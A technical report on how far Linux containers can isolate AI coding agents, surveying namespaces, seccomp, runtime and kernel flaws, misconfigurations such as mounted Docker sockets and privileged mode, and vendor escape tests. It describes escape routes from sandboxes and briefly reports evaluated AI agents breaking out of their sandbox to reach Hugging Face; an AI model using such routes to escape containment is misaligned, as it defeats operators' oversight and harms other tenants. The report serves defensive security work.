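# The limits of container sandboxing for AI agents without formal proofs of isolation

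## What a container isolates and what it shares

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop: the model picks an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files, install libraries and run programs this way, sometimes for long stretches with nobody watching. Operators cannot know beforehand what an agent will execute, so many put it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. The idea long predates AI agents. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that in systems security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources. The paper uses "AI sandbox" more broadly, for a controlled and instrumented environment for testing and evaluating AI systems, but containers are sandboxes in the security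 sense.

A container is a common type of sandbox, built from restrictions that the host's kernel places on ordinary processes. The host is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of that operating system, and it controls memory, files, devices and networking for all programs. Containers start quickly and use few resources because they share the host's running kernel. Sharing the kernel is also their weak point, because a flaw in it can undo the isolation.

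Researchers have produced formal proofs of isolation for a few small systems. These are machine-checked proofs that a model of the system never violates a stated isolation property, given listed assumptions. Linux containers have no such proof, so it is unclear how much an operator can rely on them, or whether they limit the possible loss at all. That depends partly on what the container separates and partly on the agent's blast radius, which is everything a compromised agent could read, change or trigger, weighted by the resulting loss.

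The running example in this report is a coding agent that a software team runs in a container on a Linux server. The agent can write to the project's repository, a folder on the server that the team has mounted into the container so that changes persist. It holds one access token, which it uses to push finished work to the service that hosts the team's code. The network rules let it reach that service and one package server, from which it installs libraries. The server also runs containers for other teams. The team wants the container to keep the agent from accessing those teams' files, the server's own credentials and the administrators' processes.

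### What happens when a container starts

Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. A user's request to start a container goes to the Docker daemon, a background service. According to Docker's security documentation, the daemon needs full administrator ("root") privileges unless the user opts for rootless mode. The daemon passes the request to a container runtime, usually runc, which sets up the restrictions one after another before starting the user's program. That program runs as an ordinary process on the host, so an administrator who lists the server's processes will see the agent among them.

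Namespaces limit what a process can see. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global system resource that makes the processes inside it appear to have their own copy. Linux has separate namespaces for process IDs, the tree of mounted files, network interfaces and several other resources. When the example agent lists processes, it sees only those in its own container. Its file tree holds the container's files and the mounted repository, so it has no path by which to open other teams' folders.

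Each container also gets its own network stack, but containers on a host can still exchange traffic with each other and with the outside world unless somebody restricts it. Docker compares them to physical machines plugged into one Ethernet switch. The team therefore had to add the rule that confines the example agent to two outside destinations. A few parts of the kernel have no namespace, including, according to Docker's documentation of system-call filtering, the date and time and the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys. Every container on the server shares these with the host, so Docker blocks the calls that would change the clock or access the keyring.

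Control groups measure and cap each container's memory, processor time and disk traffic, so that a runaway test suite in one container cannot use up the resources the rest of the server needs. They protect only against resource exhaustion, and according to Docker they do nothing to stop one container from reading or changing another's data.

A third set of restrictions concerns privilege. Unix traditionally let the root user do anything and restricted everyone else. Linux splits root's power into units called capabilities, so a web server can be given only the right to use a low-numbered network port. Docker keeps a short list of capabilities for each new container and drops the others, so a process can be root inside the container and still be unable to load code into the kernel or mount a disk. But it is still the same root user as on the host, with the same user number. A user namespace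 changes that by mapping the container's root to an unprivileged user outside, which would leave an escaped process with far fewer privileges. Docker has supported user namespaces since version 1.10 but leaves them off by default.

The last layer filters system calls, the requests a program makes when it needs something from the kernel, such as a file, a network connection or a new process. Seccomp (secure computing mode) is a kernel feature that checks each call against a list before the kernel acts on it. Docker's default list is an allowlist, so a call that isn't on it fails with an error. Filtering helps because most programs never use many of the calls available to them, and each blocked call leaves less of the kernel exposed, according to Tenable's configuration check *5.21 Ensure the default seccomp profile is not Disabled*.

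Docker says its default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls and describes it as "moderately protective". That figure was already in the early edition of the documentation (Docker, 2015), in a line dating from February 2016. The current page's table of significant blocked calls has more than fifty entries, though some apply only in part or only on older kernels. By either count, the filter leaves the great majority of calls open because ordinary software needs them. The table also shows that Docker added a group of calls for fast input and output to the blocked list after flaws there allowed breakouts, and recently blocked a type of socket because of a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface.

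Alongside seccomp, an administrator can turn on mandatory access control, in which the kernel enforces rules that a process cannot change even for files it owns. The two common systems are AppArmor, for which Docker ships a template, and SELinux, for which Red Hat supplies policies. Docker calls such templates an extra safety net and says they overlap a good deal with capabilities. Seccomp overlaps with capabilities too. For example, an attempt to mount a disk fails both because the process lacks the capability and because the seccomp list omits the call. If the team makes a mistake in one setting, another may well still block the action.

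### The kernel that every container shares

Suppose the example agent runs a test that opens a file. Opening a file is on the allowlist, so seccomp lets the call through. The processor switches into its privileged mode and runs kernel code that looks up the file in the container's namespace, checks the permissions and returns a handle. While it runs, this code has access to all of the machine's memory. The same code also serves the host's own programs and every other team's containers. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* (2026) describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. A container limits which calls a program can make, but the host's kernel still handles the ones it allows.

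Moore (2026), in *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security*, points out that all the mechanisms of a container are in the Linux kernel. The kernel keeps a record of each process's namespaces, capabilities and filters, and consults it at each check. An attacker who exploits an error in the kernel's handling of a permitted call to run their own code in privileged mode can alter that record and remove all the restrictions at once. Seccomp and capabilities still help because they may keep the attacker from reaching the faulty code, but they provide no second line of defense once the attacker has reached it.

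The kernel that containers share has a large codebase. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* counts 41,019,555 lines in the source tree of Linux 7.3, which was released on 18 October 2026 according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). Of these lines, 30,962,306 are code and the rest are comments and blanks. Phoronix also found that developers added nearly half a million lines of code in preparing the next version. The totals vary with the tool. For a preview of Linux 7.2, sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports about 40.4 million lines with the program that Phoronix uses and about 42.6 million with two others, mainly because the first skips a type of file that describes hardware.

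A container can reach only part of the kernel's 41 million lines. More than half of the source consists of drivers, as Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and a large part of the source is in modules that load only when the matching hardware is present. The driver for AMD graphics cards has about 6.35 million lines by sk's count, and a server without such a card doesn't need them. How much code the example agent can exercise depends on how the kernel was built and what hardware the machine has. That amount is much smaller than 41 million lines, but still far too large for anyone to read through and vouch for.

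The exact number of Linux system calls is hard to state. LTP's *Update architectures syscalls identifiers*, a March 2026 patch to a test suite for Linux, lists call numbers up to 471, but the numbering has gaps, so 471 is not a count. The change log of the Linux kernel's *syscall_64.tbl*, the table for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, shows five additions in 2025. An allowlist has an advantage over a list of forbidden calls because it blocks each new call until Docker permits it. A count of calls also understates the number of operations available, because some calls cover many. For example, ioctl passes device-specific commands to drivers, and each driver defines its own.

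The trusted computing base is all the code, hardware and settings that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the isolation, whether or not it is reliable. For the example agent, the trusted computing base includes the running kernel with its loaded modules, the processor and its firmware, the container runtime, and the Docker daemon, which has root privileges. It also includes the settings that determine which folders the team mounted, which capabilities it left in place, and who may give the daemon commands. Singh and colleagues add that a container depends on the source of its image, the packaged set of files it starts with. The daemon has to unpack that image, so a maliciously built one is an input to a privileged program.

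The trusted computing base excludes the language model, the agent's own program and the libraries it installs. If the kernel, the runtime and the settings all work correctly, the agent cannot reach the other teams' files, whatever the model outputs. This makes a sandbox attractive for software whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Opinions differ on whether a container is a security boundary. Docker concludes that its containers are "by default, quite secure", particularly when the processes inside do not run as root. Moore says that containers are "not a security boundary" and exist to control resource use. Both have a commercial interest in their positions, and Moore heads research at Edera, which sells stronger isolation for containers. They disagree less about the facts than these statements suggest, since Docker acknowledges in its documentation that the default capabilities and mounts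 may isolate incompletely, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw.

### Virtual machines and permission prompts

Unlike a container, a virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. If the example agent ran in one, its test would open a file by calling the virtual machine's kernel, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in that kernel would control only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker would need a second flaw, in the software that emulates the hardware. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts agent sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel, as containers do, and rates containers weaker than microVMs, which are small virtual machines with a minimal kernel. The ranking is based on architecture, and Prasakis notes that security also depends on how well each product is built.

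Many coding agents use a different safeguard, the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before it runs. The user judges the text of the command, and an approved command runs with whatever access the agent has. Approving "run the tests" approves everything the tests do, including whatever a newly installed library does when they load it. A prompt lets the user stop an obviously bad command. A container cannot distinguish bad commands from good ones, but it still restricts a command that the user wrongly approved.

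Written rules for the model are weaker still. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that security guidance in an agent's instruction files reaches the system only through the model, so later text can override it. They also tested four widely used personal-assistant agents and found that all four check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so an attacker who takes over the input processing can bypass the check. The study excludes coding agents as more tightly controlled, so its findings do not apply directly to the example, but a check still protects best when the program it restricts cannot reach it.

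Most users may have only prompts and rules to restrain their agents. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his professional network and his university, and he treats their answers as anecdotal.

### The threat model

A compromised agent is one that acts against its operator's interests. The most common cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a library's documentation. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text; Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they tested. A malicious user can also ask the agent directly for harmful actions. An agent can also go wrong without malicious instructions, by installing a package whose name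 it made up and a criminal has since registered, or by pursuing its task through means that nobody allowed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Prasakis, they had exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet.

The sandbox design is the same whichever of these has happened, because Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary and assumes that it has full privileges inside the sandbox. This is a harsher assumption than the one containers were developed under. Most software in containers is web servers, databases and the like, and an attacker who wants to break out must first find a flaw that lets them run code inside the container. Docker's documentation reflects this when it discusses the intruder who "manages to escalate to root within a container". A coding agent can already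 run code there as part of its job, so defenders can't stop it at initial access, the stage at which they stop many attacks. It can write a program, compile it, run it, read the error message and try again, and all of this looks much like ordinary work.

The assumption is that the compromised agent in the example can run any program inside its container, can use everything the team gave it, and starts with no other access to the host. It faces two boundaries. The first, between the container and the host, protects the server and the other teams. The second, between the container and the network, keeps the container's contents from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. Namespaces, capabilities and seccomp mostly serve the first boundary. The second depends on the rules for egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox), and a default container has hardly any of these rules.

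A container escape breaches the first boundary, giving the agent access to host resources that the container was configured to withhold. Moore lists forms of escape ranging from reading or altering the host's files to running code on the host with higher privileges. Some do not require control of the kernel. If the example agent reads a single file belonging to another team, it has escaped, even if it can do nothing else. Using its token to push a hidden backdoor into its own team's code would not be an escape, because the team gave it the repository and the token to work with.

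## Escapes through configuration and the container runtime

An operator's settings can undo a container's isolation before the agent inside acts. In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues trace escapes to misconfigured containers, flaws in the Linux kernel and flaws in the container runtime. In a misconfigured container, all the software works as designed, but the operator has granted access that cancels the isolation. A runtime flaw can allow an escape even when every setting is sound, because the privileged program that builds the container acts on files or values that the attacker controls. Updating the runtime fixes such a flaw but not a bad setting.

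### Settings that cancel the isolation

Privileged mode is the crudest of these settings. In Docker, this single option gives the container every capability, opens the host's devices to it and turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor restrictions. Operators use it when a program fails with permission errors, or when they need to run Docker inside a container, for example when a coding agent's project builds container images. Root in a privileged container can mount the server's disk and read the other teams' files from it. The kernel is working correctly when it allows the mount, because the process has the required capability.

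An operator can get nearly the same result by adding capabilities one at a time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an example that uses control groups. When a control group becomes empty, the kernel can run a clean-up program on the host as root. The program is specified in a file, which can be set to any program, so a container with enough privilege to change the file can choose what the host runs. Unit 42 notes that the technique doesn't depend on a vulnerability. It rates this family of techniques, in which the kernel launches a program for the attacker, as having the most potential impact, because it is fairly easy and ends with root on the host. Extra capabilities also expose kernel code that other containers cannot reach. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* covers a 2026 kernel flaw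 that an attacker can use only with the network-administration capability.

Teams whose agents build or test container images also have a reason to give them access to the Docker daemon's management socket, a special file through which programs send the daemon commands. With the socket mounted in its container, the example agent could start test containers whenever it needed them. But the daemon has root privileges and carries out any valid command it receives. The agent could have the daemon start a second container, privileged and with the server's whole file tree mounted, and work from there. The restrictions on the original container would remain in force but wouldn't prevent this, because they don't apply to the daemon.

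Writable host directories are risky because the host uses them too. Mounting the server's root directory gives the container access to everything on the server. A narrower mount gives it less, but Unit 42 describes a way to abuse that too. Unless the operator has turned on user namespaces, the container's root user can put a program in the shared directory and mark it to run as root, which still applies on the host. Anyone with a limited account on the host can then act as root by running that program. Unit 42 doesn't consider this a full escape because the attacker already needs access to the host. In the running example, the team might provide that access unintentionally. The repository contains build scripts and tests, and a developer who runs one directly on the server runs the agent's code outside the container, with the developer's own rights.

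Operators can also have a container share one of the host's namespaces, for instance so that a monitoring tool can see every process. Unit 42 gives the example of a process with the capability to terminate almost any other. If the container has its own process namespace, that process can terminate only processes inside the container, but in the host's namespace it could also terminate the administrators' processes.

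A container that shares the host's network namespace can reach services meant only for the host's own programs. One example is CVE-2020-15257, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. containerd, the service that manages images and containers for Docker, had left its control channel open to any root process in the host's network namespace. Only containers that shared the namespace could reach the channel, but many operators would have thought that setting harmless.

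Kubernetes permissions raise the same problem as the management socket, on a larger scale. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods on a cluster of machines called nodes. A pod can hold a credential for the cluster's central interface. If that credential allows its holder to create pods, a compromised agent can request one that is privileged or that mounts a node's root directory. Unless the administrators have set a policy against such pods, Kubernetes will start it, and the agent will have reached the host through a valid request from an authorised account. An escape on one node can also spread. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, warns that an attacker who escapes may gain access to the kubelet, the program that manages a node's pods. That would give the attacker control of every pod on the node and perhaps a path to the whole cluster.

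There is little public data on how common these settings are. Reeves and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the security company Sysdig that 58% of containers ran as root. That figure is old, and running as root is not itself an escape, although several of the techniques above depend on it. Unit 42 says containers commonly share the host's user namespace but gives no number. Neither claim covers privileged mode, mounted sockets or Kubernetes permissions. Coding agents may also differ from the web servers and databases behind older statistics, since they have more reason to build images and start containers themselves.

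### How the runtime becomes a way out

runc builds a container from outside it. Usually with root privileges on the host, it assembles the file tree from the image, mounts the folders that the operator asked for, covers certain sensitive files and applies the security labels, and only then starts the user's program. During this short period a privileged program is handling files that may have come from an attacker.

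Most of the flaws come from the difference between a path and a file handle. A path is a name, and when a program checks a path and then uses it, the kernel looks up the name twice. Between the two lookups, an attacker can put something else under that name, typically a symbolic link, which redirects to another path. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A file handle is the kernel's reference to one open file, and it keeps referring to that file even if the name changes. That makes handles safer to check, but any process that obtains a handle can use it. A convenient place for a process in a container to look for handles is /proc, a directory where the kernel presents running processes, their open handles and many of its own settings as files.

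CVE-2019-5736, made public in February 2019, let an attacker who controlled a container's contents overwrite runc's program file on the host. When runc entered the container to start a program, the container's /proc exposed a reference to that file, which the attacker could use to write to it. The next time an administrator started a container, the host ran the attacker's version as root.

The maintainers' response helped cause a later flaw, CVE-2024-21626. Aleksa Sarai, who maintains runc, then worked on a new system call that restricts how a program opens paths that an attacker might influence. According to *Another runc container breakout* (Brockmeier, 2024), runc's switch to this call produced one of the leaked handles behind the flaw. runc left a handle to a host directory open while it started the container. It also failed to check that the container's working directory, the folder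 in which its first program starts, was inside the container. An attacker who set the working directory through the leaked handle could start a process in the host's file tree, with access to all of it. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11. Three other runtimes, crun, youki and LXC, lacked some of the same checks, but Sarai found no useful handle leaking from them and judged that attackers could not exploit them.

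*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three more runc flaws, from November 2025, as related. Each lets an attacker write to kernel settings in /proc that runc should have protected. One of those settings names a program that the kernel starts on the host, with full privileges, when another program crashes. This mechanism is similar to the clean-up program that Unit 42 describes, except that here the operator need not have granted any extra privilege.

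CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc hides sensitive files. runc mounts an empty device over each file, and it finds that device by its path inside the container. If an attacker has replaced the device with a symbolic link, runc mounts the link's target instead and leaves it writable. CVE-2025-52565 is the same mistake in the code that sets up the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker redirect runc's writes, so when runc tries to apply the container's AppArmor or SELinux label, the text can end up in another file in /proc, where it may have no effect or may crash the host. Sarai thinks it plausible that an attacker could also choose the text and so break out of the container completely. The maintainers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work, but somebody reported the flaw before they had finished a thorough fix.

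The usual defences help unevenly, as Sarai's analysis of each flaw shows.

| Flaw | User namespace, or no root in the container | Default AppArmor profile | Default SELinux policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 (masked files) | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help |
| CVE-2025-52565 (console) | Blocks it | No help | Should block it |
| CVE-2025-52881 (redirected writes) | Not among the listed mitigations | No help against the full attack | No help against the full attack |

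An attacker can also combine the three vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-52881 can stop runc from applying the AppArmor or SELinux label, which removes the protection those systems offer against the other two. Layers of defence are most useful when they fail independently, but these all depend on runc to set them up. The only mitigation Sarai lists for CVE-2025-52881 is rootless mode, in which runc itself has fewer privileges.

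All three attacks depend on starting a container with custom mount settings. Sarai writes that operators who run no untrusted images are safe from them, and CNCF rates the risk as much lower where a company vets its images. The example team could still be exposed through its build system, even though its agent arrives in a container that is already running and cannot choose that container's settings. The instructions for building an image can include mount settings and are often in the project's repository, where the agent could change them and wait for the build system to run them. If that system uses a vulnerable runc, the escape happens on the build machine, which may hold more valuable credentials than the agent's server.

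The three flaws each have a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, but Sarai calculated that score for runc itself and says that it would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. However, Brockmeier knew of no widespread exploitation of container flaws as of February 2024. He couldn't say whether this was because of vigilant maintainers, trusted images, defences such as AppArmor, or the difficulty of using such flaws in real attacks.

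### GPU toolkits and the flaws of 2026

AI workloads often add another privileged program to container start-up. A container that trains or runs a model on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) needs access to the driver on the host, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up. *NVIDIAScape*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in this toolkit that Wiz researchers reported in May 2025. The toolkit uses hooks, which are programs that the runtime runs at fixed points while it builds a container. One hook ran as a privileged process on the host but took its environment variables from the container image. These settings can determine which code a program loads, so an attacker who built the image could make the hook load code from it and gain root on the host.

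This flaw, which scored 9.0, resulted from the same misplaced trust in the image, but exploiting it required no race condition or leaked handle. Wiz considers it most dangerous in AI clouds where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, because one customer could read or alter the others' data and models. Wiz concludes that a container should never be the only barrier between customers, and that a host can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside an image.

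The toolkit has had similar vulnerabilities before and since. In 2024 NVIDIA patched CVE-2024-0132, a check-then-use race that gave access to the host's file system, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). The patch was incomplete, according to an analysis by the security company Trend Micro that The Hacker News (2025) reported. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* records another check-then-use race in versions through 1.19.0, with a severity score of 8.5.

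containerd had its own set of flaws in June 2026. In a notice to the oss-security mailing list, Karp (2026) announced fixes for five, four of them in the code that serves Kubernetes. One concerned labels, the notes that an image's author can attach to it. containerd copied them to the container without checking them, and other software on the host could then treat a label as a setting and run a command from it. OSV's *CVE-2026-53488* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, gives a score of 9.4 and describes the result as root commands on the host after it has merely downloaded an image.

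Three of the other flaws involved checkpoints, which are saved states of a container. When containerd restored a container's log from a checkpoint, it followed symbolic links without checking them, so a request for the log could return any file on the host. It also applied the device settings in a checkpoint without validating them, which could add host devices and folders to the restored container on nodes with a matching configuration. A checkpoint could also cause containerd to store a malicious image under a trusted name, and other pods on the node would then run it as the trusted one. An attacker needed permission to create pods to exploit the device or image flaw, so broad Kubernetes permissions made both worse. The fifth flaw let an image crash containerd by exhausting its memory.

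Karp credits at least nine individuals or teams with finding the log flaw independently, including Anthropic using its model Claude and a Google team using Gemini. If so many people found and reported it, others could have found it without reporting it.

Some runtime flaws are less serious. OSV's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) describes an image whose device directory is a symbolic link. While preparing the container, runc would follow the link and delete host files with one particular name, or create a fixed set of links in a host directory. The attacker controls little besides the location, and the severity score is only 3.3. Docker's users were safe because Docker first places a read-only layer over the directory. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41579*, Podman and containerd do not. Whether a given version of runc is exposed therefore depends on the software that runs it.

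### The common cause and a partial defence

Reeves and colleagues looked for a cause behind the individual mistakes. They collected the 59 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for 11 container runtimes between January 2016 and March 2021, 40 of which were rated high or critical. The database entries were too short to show what an attacker would gain, so the researchers searched for working public exploits and found them for 28 flaws. They broke each exploit into steps and sorted the flaws into seven classes by cause and effect.

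| Class | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Container escape (the attacker's code runs on the host) | 13 |
| Privilege escalation by somebody already on the host | 6 |
| Limited access from the container to the host | 4 |
| Faulty update that brings back an old flaw | 2 |
| Disabling of AppArmor or SELinux | 1 |
| Privilege escalation inside the container | 1 |
| Access to the host's network | 1 |

The 13 escapes are 46% of the flaws studied, but that share may not hold for runtime flaws in general, because people may be more inclined to write and publish exploits for the worst ones. The study counted a flaw as an escape only if it let the attacker's code run on the host. Counting any access to withheld host resources would add the limited-access and network classes, along with both faulty updates, which had reintroduced escape flaws. The total would then be as many as 20.

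Nine exploits covered the 13 escapes, and in all nine the runtime had exposed a host component inside the container. Three exploits used a file handle the runtime had left accessible, as in CVE-2019-5736. Three used a component that lacked access control, such as containerd's control channel. In the other three, a host program ran in the container's filesystem, where the attacker could replace a library or plant a link. The flaws discovered since then mostly fit this pattern. CVE-2024-21626 leaked a file handle, the runc flaws of November 2025 exposed kernel settings, and NVIDIA's hook loaded code from the container image.

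The researchers then tested user namespaces as a defence. The host's root owns most of the leaked components, so a container whose root is an ordinary user on the host should have no permission to use them. The defence stopped seven of the nine exploits. The other two, CVE-2018-15664 in Docker and CVE-2019-19921 in runc, each abused a host program that ran as root while relying on files the attacker controlled. In the runc case, the race took place before the container was fully set up. A user namespace reduces the privileges of the process inside the container but not those of runc.

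The same gap was still there in 2025. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) describes CVE-2025-52881, the runc flaw for which Sarai doesn't list user namespaces as a mitigation, as a more sophisticated version of CVE-2019-19921. User namespaces would probably not have stopped the NVIDIA flaw either, because the hook was a privileged process on the host. For CVE-2019-19921, Reeves and colleagues endorse the runc developers' proposal to mount a directory by its handle instead of its path, so that a swapped link has no effect. Such a repair has to be made separately at each place where the runtime accesses a file. After the 2025 flaws, runc's maintainers audited every write operation and found no other dangerous ones, but they were still looking for a way to detect such errors automatically.

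### A management socket given on purpose

Suppose the example team mounts the Docker socket so that its agent can test images. The agent follows an injected instruction, uses the socket to start a container with the server's entire filesystem mounted, and reads another team's files. This may not count as an escape, because the team gave the agent a tool that amounts to root on the server, and every program worked as its developers intended. LXC's maintainers similarly do not treat a breakout from a container without a user namespace as a security issue, because they consider all such containers fundamentally insecure. Sarai calls this policy understandable.

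The agent's access token seems to support that view, since using it to push a backdoor would not be an escape. But the team wanted the agent to have access to the repository, whereas the socket gives it access to files that the team left out of the container's mounts. If an escape means access to host resources that the container was configured to withhold, then starting a test container through the socket is ordinary use, but reading another team's files through it is an escape. Unit 42 also lists management sockets among its escape techniques, although using one doesn't exploit a flaw.

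The mount settings are better evidence than the socket of what the team meant to withhold, so the socket is the mistake, even though it gives the agent root and therefore access to the files. If the team had instead mounted the server's root directory in the agent's own container, the files would plainly be part of what the agent was given, and the configuration as a whole would withhold nothing. Updating Docker or the kernel won't correct the mistake of exposing the socket, and a scan for outdated software won't find it. If the agent has to build images, the team can let it do so on a separate machine, or give it the socket of a rootless daemon, which has only the privileges of an ordinary user without access to the other teams' files.

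## Escapes through the shared kernel

Even if a team chooses every setting well and keeps its runtime up to date, the agent's container still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. If the code that handles one of those calls contains an error, a process in the container may be able to use it to take over the machine, including every other container on it. Developers find errors in the kernel constantly, but most never lead to an escape, because an attacker has to reach the faulty code from inside the container and then turn whatever the error allows into control of the host.

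### How one error can void every container

Many serious kernel flaws are memory-safety errors, where code reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A common type is the use-after-free, in which the kernel frees memory that held one of its internal records but keeps a pointer to it, and later follows that pointer. If an attacker has meanwhile got the kernel to store other data there, the kernel treats that data as the original record. A skilled attacker can often build on this until they can change any memory, including the record of their own privileges.

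A small logic error can have the same result. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes CVE-2026-23111, a flaw in the kernel's packet-filtering code. When a batch of changes to the filtering rules fails partway, the kernel has to restore the entries it had switched off. One misplaced exclamation mark reversed the test for which entries to restore, so the kernel skipped the ones that needed it. The resulting use-after-free let an ordinary user become root and escape from a container. The published exploit worked on two releases each of Debian and Ubuntu, and the developers fixed the flaw by changing one line.

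Whether a container can reach a flaw depends on its capabilities and filters and on how the kernel was built. CVE-2026-72018, the flaw that requires the network-administration capability, is in code that lets virtual machines communicate through shared memory. Docker doesn't grant that capability by default, so the example agent could not use the flaw. According to Cybernews, few people had examined the code because it used to run only on IBM mainframes. Developers then restructured it, and it now also runs on ordinary servers. An operator who had worked out which kernel code a container could reach would have had to repeat the work for the new version.

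Flaws also differ in what they give the attacker. One that gives control of kernel memory lets the attacker bypass every restriction, as explained earlier. Others, including several of the best-known flaws of 2026, give something narrower, such as the ability to change the contents of a file. The attacker may then become root inside the container but still face the other restrictions.

### The page-cache flaws

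When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the contents in memory, in the page cache, so that the next read is faster. All processes that read the file share this copy. Before a process modifies its own view of the data, the kernel should give it a private copy, a technique called copy-on-write. A flaw in this handling can let a process alter the shared copy of a file that it has permission only to read. The file on disk stays intact, but every program that opens the file gets the altered version until the kernel discards it. An attacker can become root by altering a program that runs as root.

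Dirty COW (2016) was a race condition in the kernel's copy-on-write code. Dirty Pipe followed in March 2022 and let an unprivileged process write to any file it could read. *Escaping Containers Using The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* (Datadog Security Labs, 2022) describes using it to escape from an unprivileged container and gain administrator rights on the host.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) revived the pattern in April 2026. A module in the kernel's cryptographic interface mishandled operations that write their output over their input. Three related flaws became public within about two weeks of Copy Fail. Dirty Frag was in the code for encrypted network traffic and in RxRPC, a protocol that lets programs call functions on other machines. Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) affected encrypted traffic carried inside TCP connections, and DirtyDecrypt (CVE-2026-31635) affected the security layer of RxRPC.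 Sean Rickerd of Red Hat expects more such flaws. He thinks researchers found a weakness in one part of the networking code and then searched neighbouring parts for the same mistaken assumption.

At least one more flaw followed, DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503). According to Linuxiac's *Canonical Confirms Ubuntu Fixes for DirtyClone Linux Kernel Flaw*, it affected the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, so administrators who had already blocked those kernel modules were safe from it. Few servers need these modules, or the cryptographic sockets that Docker's filter now blocks. Such restrictions can protect against a flaw that nobody has found yet, if it is in code the workload doesn't need.

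To turn a page-cache flaw into an escape, an attacker has to alter a file that something outside the container also uses. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, warns in its notice on Copy Fail, reproduced in OSV's *USN-8278-2* (2026), that an attacker could use the flaw to gain privileges "or possibly escape a container". For DirtyClone, Canonical considered an escape possible but knew of no public exploit that achieved one. The security blogger raesene argues in *Do containers still contain?* (2026) that AI tools have made it easy to turn a local root flaw into an escape, so a lack of public exploits may be weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

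### Red Hat's tests on OpenShift

Soon after Copy Fail was disclosed, Rickerd tried to use it to escape a container. In his first test for Red Hat, he ran the exploit in a pod on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, on a node with a vulnerable kernel. Within seconds he had root inside the container. He had assumed he could reach the host from there, but every attempt failed. He tried to access the host's files through /proc, join its namespaces, change his root directory, load code into the kernel and exploit control groups.

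Rickerd credits several defences. The pod ran in a user namespace with no useful capabilities, and SELinux restricted it as well. OpenShift also applied a security context constraint (SCC), which limits the privileges a pod may request. The pod's SCC was somewhat more permissive than OpenShift's restricted policy, so the result didn't depend on the strictest settings. He cautions that a pod deployed by an administrator in the cluster's default namespace might have behaved differently.

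The test is good evidence that root inside a container doesn't by itself give control of the host, but weaker evidence that Copy Fail can't be used to escape. Rickerd used the flaw to become root and then tried routes that depend on root's privileges. He doesn't describe using the flaw again to alter a file that the host or another container also reads, which would be a more direct route. The example agent's container would probably also lack a user namespace, one of the defences he relied on.

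A few weeks later, Rickerd ran a second test, using Fragnesia on OpenShift 4.21.15. The exploit has to create a user namespace and map its users to gain the capabilities it needs to reach the faulty networking code. He tried three configurations, each less restrictive than the one before.

| Configuration | How far the exploit got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Default pod | It could not create a user namespace | SCC and SELinux |
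| Root user allowed (the "anyuid" SCC) | It was root in the container but could not complete the namespace operations | SELinux |
| "Privileged" SCC, root user, no seccomp filter | It created a user namespace but could not map users in it | SELinux |

The second configuration is probably the most informative, since Rickerd says many organisations run older applications that way. The results show that a restriction can make a vulnerable kernel unexploitable by keeping the attacker away from the flaw. The exploit never reached the flaw, so the test couldn't show what would happen if an attacker did.

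For the third result, Rickerd doesn't say whether his pod actually ran in privileged mode, and an SCC only sets what a pod may request. If the pod was privileged, it already had every capability, and a modified exploit might not have needed the step that SELinux blocked. The pod might also have allowed some of the escapes that need no kernel flaw. Rickerd reports testing only Fragnesia in it.

Both tests covered one vendor's platform, and Rickerd works in technical marketing for that vendor. He doesn't claim the kernel was safe, though, and he recommends patching it. He also observes that most teams don't know whether their containers are configured properly until somebody tries to break out of them.

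SELinux provided most of the protection in the second test, but Docker on Ubuntu normally relies on AppArmor. The security company Qualys found flaws that let an unprivileged local user load, replace and remove AppArmor's rules, according to the Canonical notice in OSV's *USN-8096-5* (2026). Canonical lists a possible container escape among the consequences.

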